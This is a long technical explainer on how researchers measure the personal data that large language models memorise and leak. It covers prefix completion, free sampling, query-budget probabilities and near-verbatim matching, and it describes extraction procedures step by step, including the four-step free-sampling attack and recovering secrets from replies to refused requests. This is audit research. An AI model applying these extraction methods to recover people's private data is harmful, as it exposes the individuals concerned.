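# Measuring privacy leakage from large language models: prefix completion, extraction prompts and what refusals hide

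## How language models store personal data and what counts as a leak

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, much of it copied from the public web, by adjusting the numbers in a neural network (its weights, or parameters) until the network predicts those documents well. Web text contains a lot of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, such as email addresses, phone numbers, birthdays and occasionally a diagnosis. The weights store some of this data in a form that the trained model can reproduce, sometimes word for word. Researchers use privacy tests to estimate how much personal data a model has stored and under what conditions the model reproduces it.

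### Tokens, probabilities and two stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, each token taken given everything before it:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

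A language model generates text by picking one token at a time according to a rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same answer. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the answer can change each time the prompt is run.

The decoding method can determine whether a model leaks personal data. Suppose a phone number takes five tokens. After some prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct first token and 0.5 to a wrong one, then 0.9 to each later correct token. Greedy decoding picks the wrong first token, so it never produces the number. Random sampling produces it about one time in four (0.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.26).

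Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to the documents in its training set. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would do this task perfectly if it memorised what follows every prefix in that set. Real models fall far short of that. GPT-2, the OpenAI model studied in the paper, had a prediction error only about 10% smaller on its training text than on text it had never seen. Because this gap is an average, it can be small even when the model has memorised a few documents, though many researchers took small gaps as a sign that models barely memorise individual documents.

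This first stage, pre-training, produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests, producing a chat model like the one behind ChatGPT. Refusals complicate testing because they look the same whether or not the model holds the data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that most leading developers do not disclose where their training data came from. Outsiders therefore often cannot compare an output with its source.

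### Memorisation and extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which are often confused. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights encode that text in some form. Extraction happens when someone queries the model and it reproduces the text. Extraction requires memorisation, but models never reproduce some of the text they have memorised, so a failed attempt at extraction is weak evidence that the model has not memorised the text.

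Researchers mostly infer memorisation from extraction, and they need a match too long to be a coincidence. Cooper gives the field's usual minimum as 50 tokens, about 37 words. A phone number is much shorter, so memorisation of personal data is harder to establish than memorisation of a page of a novel.

The digits of pi are a harmless example of how the prompt can change how much memorized text a model reproduces. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", greedy decoding continued correctly for 25 digits. When they put "pi is" in front of the number, the same model with the same weights reached 799 digits.

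Much memorisation is desirable. A model should complete a sentence about the capital of Rhode Island with "Providence". *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) contrasts this with a model that supplies a private person's phone number and address.

The GPT-2 study was the first large demonstration that unwelcome memorisation happens in practice. The team generated 600,000 passages from the largest GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, starting from either nothing or a few words of web text. They ranked the passages by signs of memorisation, such as a much higher probability under the large model than under a smaller one. They then picked 1,800 from the top of the rankings, searched the web for each by hand, and had GPT-2's creators check them against the original training data.

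Memorised training text made up 604 of the 1,800 passages. Most of it was mundane, such as news, error logs and software licences, but 46 passages named individuals in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The team also recovered the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

All of this was already on the public web, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2. Leaking it can still be harmful, because someone who posts a phone number as the contact for a software project has not agreed to have it appear in a stranger's conversation with a chatbot.

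The figure of 604 is a lower bound, which the team call extremely loose because they inspected so few of the passages they had generated. It also doesn't measure how much a current chat model would leak, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and wasn't trained to refuse requests.

### Why repetition and size increase memorisation

One document in GPT-2's training data repeated the same web links, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times. A medium-sized version could reproduce about half of those, and the smallest could reproduce none without extra help.

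*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested in a controlled experiment how repeating a text in the training data affects memorisation. The researchers trained matching models with and without inserted texts, including invented biographies, and randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. Models memorised more when texts were repeated more often, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies to memorise a text than one with 1 billion. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

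The final model had not retained texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run.

Models can memorize personal details even when the copies in the training data are not identical. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes work in which models memorize by combining partly overlapping texts. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography and could still retrieve the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who had only a name was more successful against the larger of these models than against one trained on exact copies. Deleting exact duplicates therefore leaves much of the problem in place, since one person's details may appear on a dozen differently worded pages.

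In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why larger models retain more from rare items. Every training step adjusts weights that many kinds of text share. In a small model, updates from common text overwrite what the model learned from a rare item before that item appears again. A larger model can learn the common text thoroughly, after which updates from that text become weak, and what it learned from the rare item lasts long enough for the next exposure to build on it.

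In experiments that added artificial tasks at controlled rates to the training of models with up to 4 billion parameters, the models learned less well when the same number of examples was spaced further apart. The tasks had a pattern to learn, so applying this result to a single person's phone number is an extrapolation, though the timing results in *Hubble* fit it well.

How much a model memorises depends on its family as well as its size. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, gave 20 open base models 32 tokens of training text and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 32 exactly. The share of exact matches rose steadily with model size within each family, but it differed by up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, trained on computer code, came close to 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2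 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. So a more capable model may well memorise a smaller share of its training data, and a rate measured on one family is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Three things called leakage

People use the word "leak" for three different events. A model may reproduce training data from its weights. It may reveal something from its context, meaning the current conversation and any files or notes a user or company has supplied, even if that information was never in the weights. It may also infer a fact about a person, such as by guessing their home town from their writing. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) explains that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, while inference works on any text shown to the model.

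Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, give a more detailed classification of privacy risks, adding breaches at the company running the service and AI agents that gather scattered public facts about someone. They reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training-data leakage or with protecting chats from direct exposure. They argue that the most pressing harms lie elsewhere. Their argument about priorities is fair, but it doesn't make memorisation any easier to measure.

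Leakage from context can be hard to see. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The team then made ordinary requests that never mentioned the secret, and trained a separate program to guess the number from the replies. In the best configurations, this program recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6.

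The proposed explanation is that a model instructed to protect a number avoids producing it, and this avoidance is statistically detectable. In an open model that the team could examine at each stage of training, the leak was larger in the finished chat model than in the base model.

These results are best cases for the attacker, who had to know the length of the secret. The secrets were also random digits, and two of the eight models leaked nothing usable when the secret had four or more digits. Even so, the study clearly shows that a model can refuse correctly and still leak the secret. From here on, "leakage" means the first kind, in which a model reproduces training data stored in its weights.

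### Who might get the data out

How much personal data an attacker can extract from a model depends on their access to it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, classifies extraction by level of access, and four levels cover most cases.

An ordinary user types prompts and reads replies, and may encounter memorised text without any bad intentions. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised training passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published from GPT-3.

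An attacker who knows part of a record can extract the rest more easily. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an attacker who has the true beginning of a training text and wants the rest, as a former colleague or a data broker with half a file might. In *Hubble*, attackers who knew most of a biography could almost always identify the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller training set, if the biography had appeared 16 times in that set. Attackers who knew only the name were much less accurate.

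Someone who can retrain a model may also be able to extract text it has memorised. Several companies sell fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and gets back an altered copy of the model. Cooper recounts experiments by Javi Rando and Florian Tramèr, who fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised in earlier training. The fine-tuning changed how their copy behaved but left the widely deployed version untouched.

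Finally, someone may have the model's weights. Many developers publish weights without the training data, and *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) gives Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Anyone who downloads such a model can read the probability of any token, run as many queries as their hardware allows, and retrain the model, all without going through the filters on the company's website.

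The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, set out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The likelihood that someone extracts the data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which went out for consultation in July 2026, restate the underlying rule that anonymous data relates to no identified or identifiable person.

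Suppose a tester asks a chat model for the phone numbers of a thousand private people and gets none of them. This score of zero doesn't show whether the model stored the numbers. They may never have been in the training data, or may have appeared once, early in training, and left no trace. The weights may also hold several hundred of them that the test missed because the model refused or the prompts were too short. Someone with a copy of the weights might be able to extract those numbers within hours.

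## Prefix completion and free sampling: the standard tests of memorised text

Researchers mostly look for memorised text in one of two ways. In prefix completion, a tester who has the training data gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In free sampling, the tester generates a huge amount of text from prompts unrelated to any particular record, then searches the output for passages that also occur in the training data. Neither test distinguishes personal data from other text, so a memorised software licence counts as much as a memorised home address.

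### How prefix completion works

Prefix completion starts with a passage from the training data, split into a prefix p and a suffix x. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call x discoverably memorised if the model produces x when given p. They write this as Gen(p) = x, where Gen is the model together with its decoding rule.

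In the usual version, the passage is 100 tokens long. The model receives the first 50 and generates the next 50 by greedy decoding. The passage counts as memorised only if all 50 generated tokens match the original. The score is the share of passages that count as memorised.

With greedy decoding, the test needs only one run per passage, but it misses suffixes that appear only under random sampling.

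Running the test on a whole training set takes too long. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated that one pass over an 800-gigabyte dataset with a 6-billion-parameter model would take more than 30 years on one graphics processor. They instead tested samples of about 50,000 passages. Later testers have also used samples, and the choice of sample greatly affects the results.

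Prefix and suffix lengths are conventions that vary between papers. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses prefixes of 16, 32 and 50 tokens, each with a suffix of the same length. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web text, cuts each document to at most 4,096 tokens, gives the model the first half, and counts how many consecutive words match the original before the first difference. For over 99% of documents, six or fewer words matched. This result is reassuring, but it is not directly comparable with a 50-token exact-match rate.

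### What raises and lowers the score

The 2022 study is still the main reference for how the score behaves. Carlini, Lee and their co-authors tested GPT-Neo, a family of four base models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the models' public training dataset. These models are small and old by current standards, and the percentages below don't describe current models.

For most of the experiments, the team deliberately over-represented repeated text. They picked 1,000 passages for each combination of length and number of copies, so passages with 800 copies were as common in the sample as passages with seven. This makes trends visible but pushes the rates far above those for randomly chosen passages.

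On this sample, a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed. Most of the score comes from memorisation, with a small part from guessing. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The ones it got right were mostly number sequences, common phrases or a few tokens repeated over and over.

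Repetition had a similar effect, with the rate rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies. Models did complete passages that occurred only a few times, but rarely. Removing exact duplicates from the training data cut the rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the clean-up had missed some near-copies.

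Prefix length is the factor testers control. The largest model completed 33% of the passages with a 50-token prefix and 65% with a 450-token prefix. A longer prefix identifies the source document more precisely, which raises the probability of the true continuation. The study calls this the discoverability phenomenon.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that a longer prefix extracts more text only if the model has memorised text that shorter prefixes missed. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), longer prefixes helped much less with four-token names than with 50-token suffixes, probably because many of the names, such as "United States of America", were easy to produce without any special prompt.

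Text that a model reproduces only after a long prompt is safer in practice, because an attacker is unlikely to have 450 exact tokens from the document that contains someone's address. But an auditor who uses the standard 50-token prefix will also miss that text. On this sample, prompting with the standard prefix extracted only about half as much as prompting with the long one.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as a match. Among passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the model's continuations matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the Pile. A prefix that occurs in many documents can have several genuine continuations, and the usual test accepts only one of them. Changing the decoding method made less difference. Beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations and picks the most probable overall, raised the rate by just under 2 percentage points on average.

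Finally, the team repeated the test on a sample drawn evenly from the whole dataset. With 950 tokens of prefix, the largest model completed 7% of the passages, the smallest 4%, and GPT-2 2%. They concluded that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

### What model reports publish

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) describe prefix completion as the standard metric both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models. Google's reports on its PaLM, Gemini and Gemma models and Meta's report on Llama 3 have included memorisation audits.

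The 2024 reports set the pattern for later ones. *Gemma* (2024) treats the share of discoverably memorised text as a reasonable upper bound on what an attacker could extract. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a memorisation rate below 0.1%, with more memorisation of code, wiki pages and scientific text than of other sources.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses 50-token prefixes and suffixes from a large sample spread evenly across the training sources. It counts a passage as approximately memorised if the model's continuation is within an edit distance of 10%, so that at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn the 50 tokens into the original. The results appear only as bars on a logarithmic chart, so readers can see that Gemma 3 memorised much less than earlier models but can't read off an exact rate. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has a similar chart and trend.

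Near-copies make up a much larger share of memorised text in Gemma 3 than in the first Gemma. Counting approximate matches increased the measured amount of memorised text by about 50% for the first Gemma and, according to Google DeepMind, by about 24 times for Gemma 3. An exact-match rate alone would therefore miss nearly all the memorised text that Gemma 3 reproduces, because most of it has a few tokens changed.

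Both 2025 reports also cover personal data. Google DeepMind ran the memorised outputs through a detection service whose deliberately broad rules flag many things that aren't personal data, and it found nothing for Gemma 3 or for the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models. This is good evidence about long memorised passages but weaker evidence about phone numbers, because the check covers only outputs that count as memorised. If a model reproduces someone's number correctly but gets six of the surrounding tokens wrong, the passage fails the matching rule and the detector never checks the number.

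Some developers have reported finding no memorisation. The team behind Apertus, a family of open models, planted texts from Project Gutenberg in the training data up to 128 times each. They trained the models with a method that skips some tokens, which makes it hard to learn a long passage in full. According to *Apertus* (2025), the overlap between the models' 500-token continuations and the originals was no higher than for unrelated Gutenberg texts.

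*VaultGemma* (2025) also reports no detectable memorisation. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model. The test used about a million passages, each split in the standard way into a 50-token prompt and the 50-token continuation the model would have to reproduce.

Finding no memorised text in a million passages is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a model has memorised little. The true rate for passages drawn the same way is very likely below about 3 in a million. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 100 billion passages of 100 tokens, so that rate would still allow for 300,000 memorised passages. Also, most text drawn evenly from a training set occurs there only once or a few times, and models rarely memorise such text.

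In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test on text that a model is more likely to have memorised. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, leaving out trivial ones such as repeated words. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly and 12.7% within an edit distance of 10%. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, trained without the privacy protection, completed 10.9% exactly.

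Google hasn't released VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside the company can count how often the passages appeared in it. Diwan and colleagues also didn't run the test on comparable text from outside the training data, so some of the 7.6% may be correct by chance. Still, a rate of zero on average text is compatible with several per cent on repeated text, because differential privacy limits the influence of one example, and a passage with many copies counts as many examples. The rate on repeated text is more relevant to someone whose contact details appear on a dozen websites.

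Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. When Google tested the first Gemma on the same basis as the older PaLM models, Gemma appeared to memorise far less. The small overlap between their training data lowered Gemma's score. A different estimate put Gemma's memorisation rate at about PaLM's level.

Unlike earlier reports in the series, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorisation rate. On this subject it mentions only that the developers filtered the training data to reduce recitation and remove certain personal information. Recent figures therefore come mainly from researchers working on models with public training data. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, 50-token prefixes from Wikipedia, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want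 To?* (2026) reports rates of about 2% for two other open models.

### How free sampling works

Most attackers don't have the training data, so Nasr and colleagues define a second kind of memorisation to describe what these attackers could obtain. A training text is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it.

The definition allows any prompt, so no number of failed attempts can establish that a text isn't extractable. Free sampling can therefore give only a lower bound on how much text is extractable. Cooper and colleagues would also tighten the definition, calling a text extractable only if the model assigns it a higher probability than comparable text outside its training data and would almost certainly output it within a realistic number of queries.

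Nasr and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Download 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and cut out random blocks of five tokens to use as prompts. The blocks are there to make the outputs varied, and they contain no information about any target.
2. Give the model one prompt at a time and save what it generates, until there are a billion tokens of output.
3. Build a search index over the training set. The team used a suffix array, a list of every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A computer can find a phrase in it by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.
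4. Count every stretch of output, at least 50 tokens long, that appears word for word in the training set. Discard stretches with little variety, such as rows of spaces or lists of numbers.

The team applied this to nine open base models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens were part of memorised passages. That percentage is hard to interpret, because a model that produced the same licence agreement a thousand times would have a high percentage while revealing almost nothing. The team therefore also counted distinct memorised 50-token sequences and found between 365,000 and 2.9 million per model.

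The number of memorised sequences found depends heavily on how long the sampling goes on. At first, Pythia 1.4B (another model trained on the Pile) produced new memorised sequences faster than the larger GPT-Neo 6B. Then it began repeating earlier ones, and GPT-Neo overtook it. A tester who stopped early would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Estimating the total from a short run is also unreliable. The team used a statistical method that estimates the chance that the next sequence will be new from how often each one has appeared so far. Based on the first billion tokens, it predicted a total of about 3.6 million distinct sequences for GPT-Neo 6B. After generating 500 times as much text, the team had found more than 30 million.

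### Why the threshold is 50 tokens

To find how long a match must be to rule out coincidence, Nasr and colleagues compared news articles written after the largest training datasets had been assembled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run of more than 25 tokens. They doubled this to a threshold of 50 tokens to be very conservative.

In the Pile, which includes a lot of computer code, 50 tokens average only 25 words rather than the usual 37.

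The test on OLMo 2 supports a threshold of this size. Cooper and colleagues gave the model Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and similar passages from later articles, which it shouldn't have seen.

| Length of suffix | Completed, training passages | Completed, later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, false matches made up about a quarter of the apparent memorisation, judging by how often the model also matched unseen text. With 50-token suffixes, false matches almost disappeared. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to match older text that the model had probably learned from.

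A long match does not prove memorisation. A model can continue a predictable sequence, such as a count from 1 to 100, without having memorised it, and GPT-2's 6% on the Pile came largely from text of this sort. The free-sampling procedure therefore filters out low-variety output as well as short matches.

Most phone numbers and email addresses are too short to meet this threshold, but *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model could reproduce personal details when given a prefix of as few as 10 tokens.

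### What each test misses

Nasr and colleagues compared the two tests directly. They took 16,647 passages from the Pile for which the 2022 study had published prefix-completion results on GPT-Neo 6B, and checked which of them also appeared in free sampling from the same model. They generated several hundred billion tokens, far more than the usual billion.

| | Found by prefix completion | Missed by prefix completion |
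|---|---|---|
| **Found by free sampling** | 1,799 | 618 |
| **Missed by free sampling** | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Prefix completion found 5,010 passages in total and free sampling found 2,417. Neither figure is a good guide to the Pile as a whole. Prefix completion succeeded on 30% of these passages, whereas studies with prefixes of about 50 tokens usually find a rate near 1% for an entire training set.

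Free sampling recovered 36% of the passages that prefix completion had found, which Nasr and colleagues thought surprisingly high for a method that uses no training text. The 2020 study of GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorised passages. The overlap showed that this was mostly because checking by hand was too slow to find the memorised text in the model's output, not because the model rarely produced it.

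Free sampling is unreliable for checking whether a model has memorised a particular record. Even after several hundred billion tokens, it had missed 64% of the passages that the model would complete if given the right prefix. The method collects whatever the model tends to produce from unrelated prompts, so a passage that comes out only after a specific opening may never appear.

Prefix completion did better, but it missed 618 passages that free sampling found, about a quarter of free sampling's total. Nasr and colleagues suspect greedy decoding is the cause, since another prompt or a random draw might have produced the right suffix. Because of these misses, the prefix-completion rate isn't an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, although developers and researchers often describe it as one.

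Neither test found the remaining 11,019 passages, but some of these are probably memorised too. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches, using the number of fish caught both times. Applied to this table, the same method gives 5,010 × 2,417 ÷ 1,799, or about 6,700 memorised passages. The two tests together found 5,628, so roughly 1,100 would be memorised but undetected.

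The true number is probably higher. The fish calculation assumes that the two catches are independent, but here they aren't, because both tests find text with many copies more easily. That makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. Nasr and colleagues decided against using the method for a related purpose because a model is much more likely to output some memorised sequences than others, which also makes the method undercount.

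### Checking outputs when the training set is secret

Both tests require access to the training data, which outsiders often don't have. Testers take the prompts for prefix completion from that data, and they compare the output of free sampling against it to identify memorised text.

To check free samples without the model's training data, Nasr and colleagues searched a 9-terabyte collection of text, most of it from the web, which they combined from four large public datasets. If a long and varied stretch of output appears in the collection word for word, the model almost certainly learned it from a copy somewhere. The index was 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one very large machine.

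This collection let the team test models whose training data they had never seen. They found about 166,000 distinct memorised sequences of 50 tokens in a billion tokens of GPT-2 output. This count isn't directly comparable with the 604 passages from the 2020 study, because a single 100-token passage contains 51 overlapping sequences of 50 tokens, but the gap is far too big for overlap alone to explain.

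The substitute collection can confirm that text was memorised only if it contains that text. When the team shrank the collection to 200 gigabytes, they found less than a fifth as much memorised text. They estimated that doubling the original 9 terabytes to 18 would reveal about 20% more.

This also complicates comparisons between models. Mistral 7B produced 13 times as many confirmed sequences as the similarly sized Falcon 7B, which could in principle be only because the collection resembled Mistral's training data more closely. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this could explain such a large difference, and their doubt seems reasonable because one of the four datasets in the collection was part of Falcon's own training data.

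To see how much the collection was missing, the team searched Google by hand for each of 494 ChatGPT outputs. They confirmed 150 as memorised, while the automatic check against the 9-terabyte collection had found 70, less than half as many. Part of the difference comes from the matching rule, since the people searching accepted nearly identical text and the automatic check required exact 50-token matches. The rest comes from pages that Google had indexed and the collection lacked.

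The shortfall may be worse for personal data, because public datasets and search engines cover openly available text, while a model's training data may also include licensed archives, customer conversations or since-deleted web pages. If a model reproduced a medical note from one of these sources, neither the 9-terabyte collection nor Google would contain a match, and the tester would record a real patient's details as invented by the model.

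## How likely a memorised record is to come out over many queries

Prefix completion with greedy decoding tests each record once, and the tester records whether the model produced the right suffix. Deployed chatbots mostly sample instead, so a prompt that fails ninety-nine times may succeed on the hundredth, and a determined user can keep trying. The probability that a record comes out on a single query is more useful than a yes or no, because a tester can use it to calculate how likely the record is to come out over ten queries or ten thousand.

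### How greedy decoding misses likely suffixes

A single token can prevent greedy decoding from producing a memorised 50-token suffix, as happened with the phone number in the first section. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 49 tokens in the suffix and 0.4 to the remaining one, where a rival token has 0.45. Greedy decoding never produces this suffix because it always picks the rival token. Random sampling produces it in about 24% of attempts (0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.24), so someone who tries ten times has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once.

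Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found a real case very like this in Pythia 12B. The first 36 tokens of the true suffix were all the model's first choice, the 37th was its second choice, and the last 13 were first choices again. Greedy decoding chose a different 37th token and never returned to the true suffix, while sampling produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

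Another of their examples is a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player. The greedy answer put the player in the 1984 Olympics, but the article gives 1988. Sampling reproduced the article's text, with the right year, about 9% of the time. A test that used only greedy decoding would have recorded a wrong answer and missed the memorised text.

The team used top-k sampling with k = 40. At each step the model draws only from its 40 most probable tokens, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1.

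### From one query to many

Let q be the probability that one query produces the true suffix. If the queries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the suffix appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a record (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this is at least p. Solving for the number of queries gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

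With q = 0.001, for example, a 90% chance of seeing the suffix takes about 2,300 queries.

| Probability per query (q) | Queries for a 10% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 106 | 693 | 2,302 |

A tester can find q without running thousands of queries by feeding the model the prefix followed by the true suffix and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each suffix token. This takes about as much computation as one greedy test but requires access to the token probabilities. As a check, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

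They don't recommend values for n and p, because the right choice depends on the data. A 10% chance of leakage is harmless for a stock phrase but may be unacceptable for a patient's diagnosis. For a deliberate attack, n is the number of queries the attacker can send, which the provider can restrict by limiting each account's query rate. For accidental leaks, n is the number of times any user enters a similar prompt, which could be large on a popular service.

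An attacker with 2,300 different answers also has to recognise the right one. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means. A diagnosis is harder to check, so the formula probably overstates the practical risk for that kind of data.

### How far greedy scores differ from the risk

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's correspondence that is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With enough queries, top-40 sampling could extract 9.04%, about seven times as many. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between the two measures is still informative.

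The sampled rate levels off because top-40 sampling picks only from the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step. If any token of the true suffix falls outside the top 40 at its step, the attacker can't extract that suffix with this method, however many queries they make.

A greedy score can overstate what one person sees in a short session and understate what an attacker collects over many queries. If a passage counts only when it has at least a 99.9% chance of appearing, the smaller model needed more than 169 queries per passage to reach its greedy rate. With a 50% threshold, it needed more than 17.

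Greedy scores can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on the same emails, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling at every number of queries. The gap between greedy and sampled rates widened with model size and with repetition. The repetition test used phone numbers that occur several times in the Pile, with the text before each number as the prompt.

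With hundreds of thousands of queries, a model might produce a suffix by luck. To check this, the team repeated the test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model hadn't trained on. When they required a 90% chance of success, 500,000 queries per email reproduced 0.3% of the unseen emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Spam isn't very similar to office correspondence, so this control is fairly rough, but the fifteenfold difference makes luck unlikely as the main explanation for the Enron result.

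In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) reached a similar conclusion with two older model families, Llama and OPT. Sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 attempts per passage, and 20 attempts were enough in all but one comparison. At 30 attempts, the usual extraction rate understated the risk by a factor of up to 2.14.

That factor depends on Tiwari and Suh's rule that a passage counts as leaked within 30 queries if its probability per query is above 1 in 30. By the formula above, a passage just over that threshold has only a 64% chance of appearing in 30 queries, so the rule somewhat overcounts these borderline passages.

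On average, longer prefixes and larger models extract more, but about a third of the passages were easiest to extract with a prefix of intermediate length. Among four-token names of people, places and organisations, the share was 33% to 41%. For a particular person's record, it therefore makes sense to try several prefix lengths and use the highest extraction probability.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, the most recent work on query budgets, shows that a model can memorise much more text than it reliably reproduces over many queries. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, counting text as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was at least 95% likely to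 appear word for word within 100,000 queries.

Some of the rest had probabilities around 10⁻²¹. Extracting such a passage by sampling would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A provider could reasonably treat this text as safe from ordinary users, at least with the prompts tested. But it is still in the weights, and a different prompt or further training could raise its probability.

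### Counting copies that are nearly exact

All these rates require every token to match. A model that adds a space after a dash fails the test even if it reproduces everything else.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measure the total probability of all continuations close to the true suffix. In their main experiments, "close" means within five edits in 50 tokens, the same tolerance that Google DeepMind used for Gemma 3.

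Adding up those probabilities directly is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a given suffix by two substitutions or fewer. Sampling is possible but slow. For a passage with a risk of 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, which would contain around 100 hits. A test set of 10,000 such passages would need a billion samples.

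The new method is an adapted form of beam search:

1. Start from the prefix and keep up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. Extend each of them with the 40 tokens that top-40 sampling allows. This gives up to 800 candidates, each with an exact probability.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat.
4. At the 50th token, keep all 800. Pick out those within five edits of the true suffix and add up their probabilities.

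The sum can't exceed the true risk, because it includes only some of the qualifying continuations. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples and gives the same result every time.

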